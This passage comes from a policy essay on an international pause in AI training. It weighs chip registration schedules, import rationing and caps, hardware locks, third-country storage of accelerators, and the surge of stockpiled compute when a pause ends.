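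*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing a temporary pause. Its "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily halt training above a certain amount of compute, using export controls, production quotas and limits built into the chips. The paper focuses more on listing mechanisms than on setting a timetable, and many of the hardware mechanisms are not yet ready to use, according to the paper.

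The usual plan for existing chips is to count them once and then monitor them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that governments locate accelerators at a starting date through declarations and inspections, then use cameras or devices on the chips to make sure the chips aren't moved. They add that export controls make this easier because fewer governments then have enough compute to matter.

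The draft treaty gives its members 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. An appendix sets out a more gradual schedule:

| Time after the treaty takes effect | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| 1 day | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| 10 days | More than 1,000 |
| 100 days | More than 100 |
| 2 years | All above 16 |

Scher and colleagues concede that going in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. To limit this, they would start with the largest sites. Most accelerators sit in a few very large data centres that are hard to hide, so inspectors can secure most of the world's compute within days and deal with the rest gradually. A coalition could pace its denial the same way, stopping sales to the largest data centres at once while giving universities and hospitals longer.

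Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden stock is where such agreements would fail first. A government can stop new production because only a handful of factories make the parts. But satellites reliably spot only data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, and smaller clusters will be enough to break the rules as training methods improve. If the coalition controls new supply, it has to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. A notice period gives people a last chance to add to the hidden stock before that search.

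The proposals also rely on chips wearing out. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an accelerator at "only a few years", so they would make it harder to sell chipmaking tools than chips, even between members. In a halt that lasts for decades, an outsider's stock would dwindle to almost nothing, but wear makes little difference in a short pause. A target that retires 15 per cent of its remaining stock each year, as in the worked example, still has 72 per cent of its original accelerators after two years and 44 per cent after five.

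### Designs between sudden and gradual

A coalition can keep some of the benefits of notice without letting the target build a large stockpile. The simplest way is to give a year's notice but cap each buyer's imports during that year at a baseline from before the announcement, such as its imports in the year before anyone proposed the pause. In the worked example, this turns an 18 per cent gain for the target over a two-year pause into a 10 per cent loss.

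The coalition would need the licensing system in place before it made the announcement, or buyers would place their orders while officials were still writing the rules. The system would also have to cover components, because a baseline for accelerators alone would lead buyers to rush for HBM and dies instead, which Chinese companies have stockpiled most successfully.

Metered supply replaces the cut with a ration. If the coalition halved the target's imports to 30 units from the first day and kept them there, the target would have 18 per cent less compute over two years than with free access. That is nearly twice the effect of a year's notice with a baseline, and the target's stock would never shrink, so its leaders would not see their time to act running out. Rationing suits a short pause better than a long one, because deliveries never stop, and over five years it reduces compute by 28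 per cent, against 37 per cent for the delayed cut.

The coalition could also adjust a ration, selling more if the target cooperated or raising and lowering the amount with the growth of the coalition's own stock. But it would be supplying accelerators to a state that is still training, which its own companies, forbidden to train, would find hard to accept.

Some proposals would control the use of chips as well as their sale. Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that several governments would have to keep renewing, so that a chip stops working if one of them refuses. A cutoff would then take effect almost immediately. But the locks would also make accelerators much more like Japan's oil, because a state whose chips will stop next month has to use them before then, a deadline that ordinary accelerators don't impose. The locks would not work on chips already in use, and Scher and colleagues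 think secure versions need another two to five years of development.

For rented compute, a wind-down for existing users is the natural compromise, like the 90 days in the American rule of November 2026. The main risk is that the tenant rushes through one last large training run. The coalition could prevent this by ending training first while letting the tenant keep serving its customers. Training requires accelerators to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips to allow running models but not training them. Their example is 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. Such a wind-down would avoid disrupting hospitals and shops that use the models every day. It would be less safe if running existing models could speed up AI research, and Scher and colleagues already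 expected that to make monitoring harder.

Registering or storing chips would let the target keep buying them but not use them yet. Deliveries during the notice period would go to a warehouse in a third country, with inspectors from both sides, and the target would collect them when the pause ended. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong show that chips can sit unused for months, although Beijing put them there for its own reasons and controls the territory. Scher and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which treaty members would move their main AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it if a member withdrew.

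A store of this kind makes the promise to end the pause easier to believe. To break that promise, the coalition would have to seize chips the target had already paid for, in front of the host government. Without the store, it could simply not issue licences. The store would also give the target something to lose by breaking the pause. But stored chips go out of date. If the coalition's compute doubles every year, a store equal to a tenth of it today would equal a fortieth after two years and less than a three-hundredth after five. A target would probably accept storage only for a short pause, or ask to exchange the stored chips for newer ones at the end.

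Restoring supply in steps would ease the coalition's fear of decline, since it has less reason to act against a target that recovers over five years than one that recovers in one. A first delivery before the official end would also be better evidence of good faith than any statement. But the coalition could stop at any step, and China has seen enough American reversals to expect that it might. A schedule of fixed amounts and dates would be more convincing than steps that depend on the coalition's judgement.

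### The surge when the pause ends

A pause in training does not by itself stop anyone from buying accelerators. If the coalition keeps doubling its stock every year, it will end a two-year pause with four times the compute it started with, and a five-year pause with 32 times as much. All of it will be available for training as soon as the pause ends.

Better methods could multiply this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that rate during the pause, the next model could have 36 times as much effective compute after two years, and nearly 8,000 times as much after five. The second figure is probably much too high, because researchers learn a lot from training large models and would not be training them during the pause. But even the hardware alone would let a laboratory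 skip several generations of models, and the safety tests it had developed during the pause might not cover the new model.

The surge also makes the target less willing to wait. The target knows when the pause will end, and that the coalition will then start using several years of stored accelerators to build better models while the target has little to respond with. Its steepest decline would therefore begin when the pause ends, so its incentive to act is strongest in the last months before then. An earlier stockpile would narrow the gap only slightly. A target that had a year's notice comes out of a two-year pause with 202 units instead of 100, against the coalition's 2,000.

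Two of the proposed mechanisms would make the surge smaller. The draft treaty allows a cap on the world's yearly production of accelerators, set high enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses, so that no member can stockpile chips and then withdraw. It also restricts research into more efficient training. Both would be expensive. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose most of their growth, and a coalition whose members had accepted a two-year pause in training might not also accept a two-year halt in building data centres.

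Even without production limits, the coalition could raise the permitted size of training runs in steps after the pause, for instance fourfold every six months, so that its laboratories test each generation before they train the next. It would need to keep the pause's registers and inspectors for at least another year. The limits would also have to bind the coalition as tightly as the target, or the target would have a strong reason to start its own largest run early.
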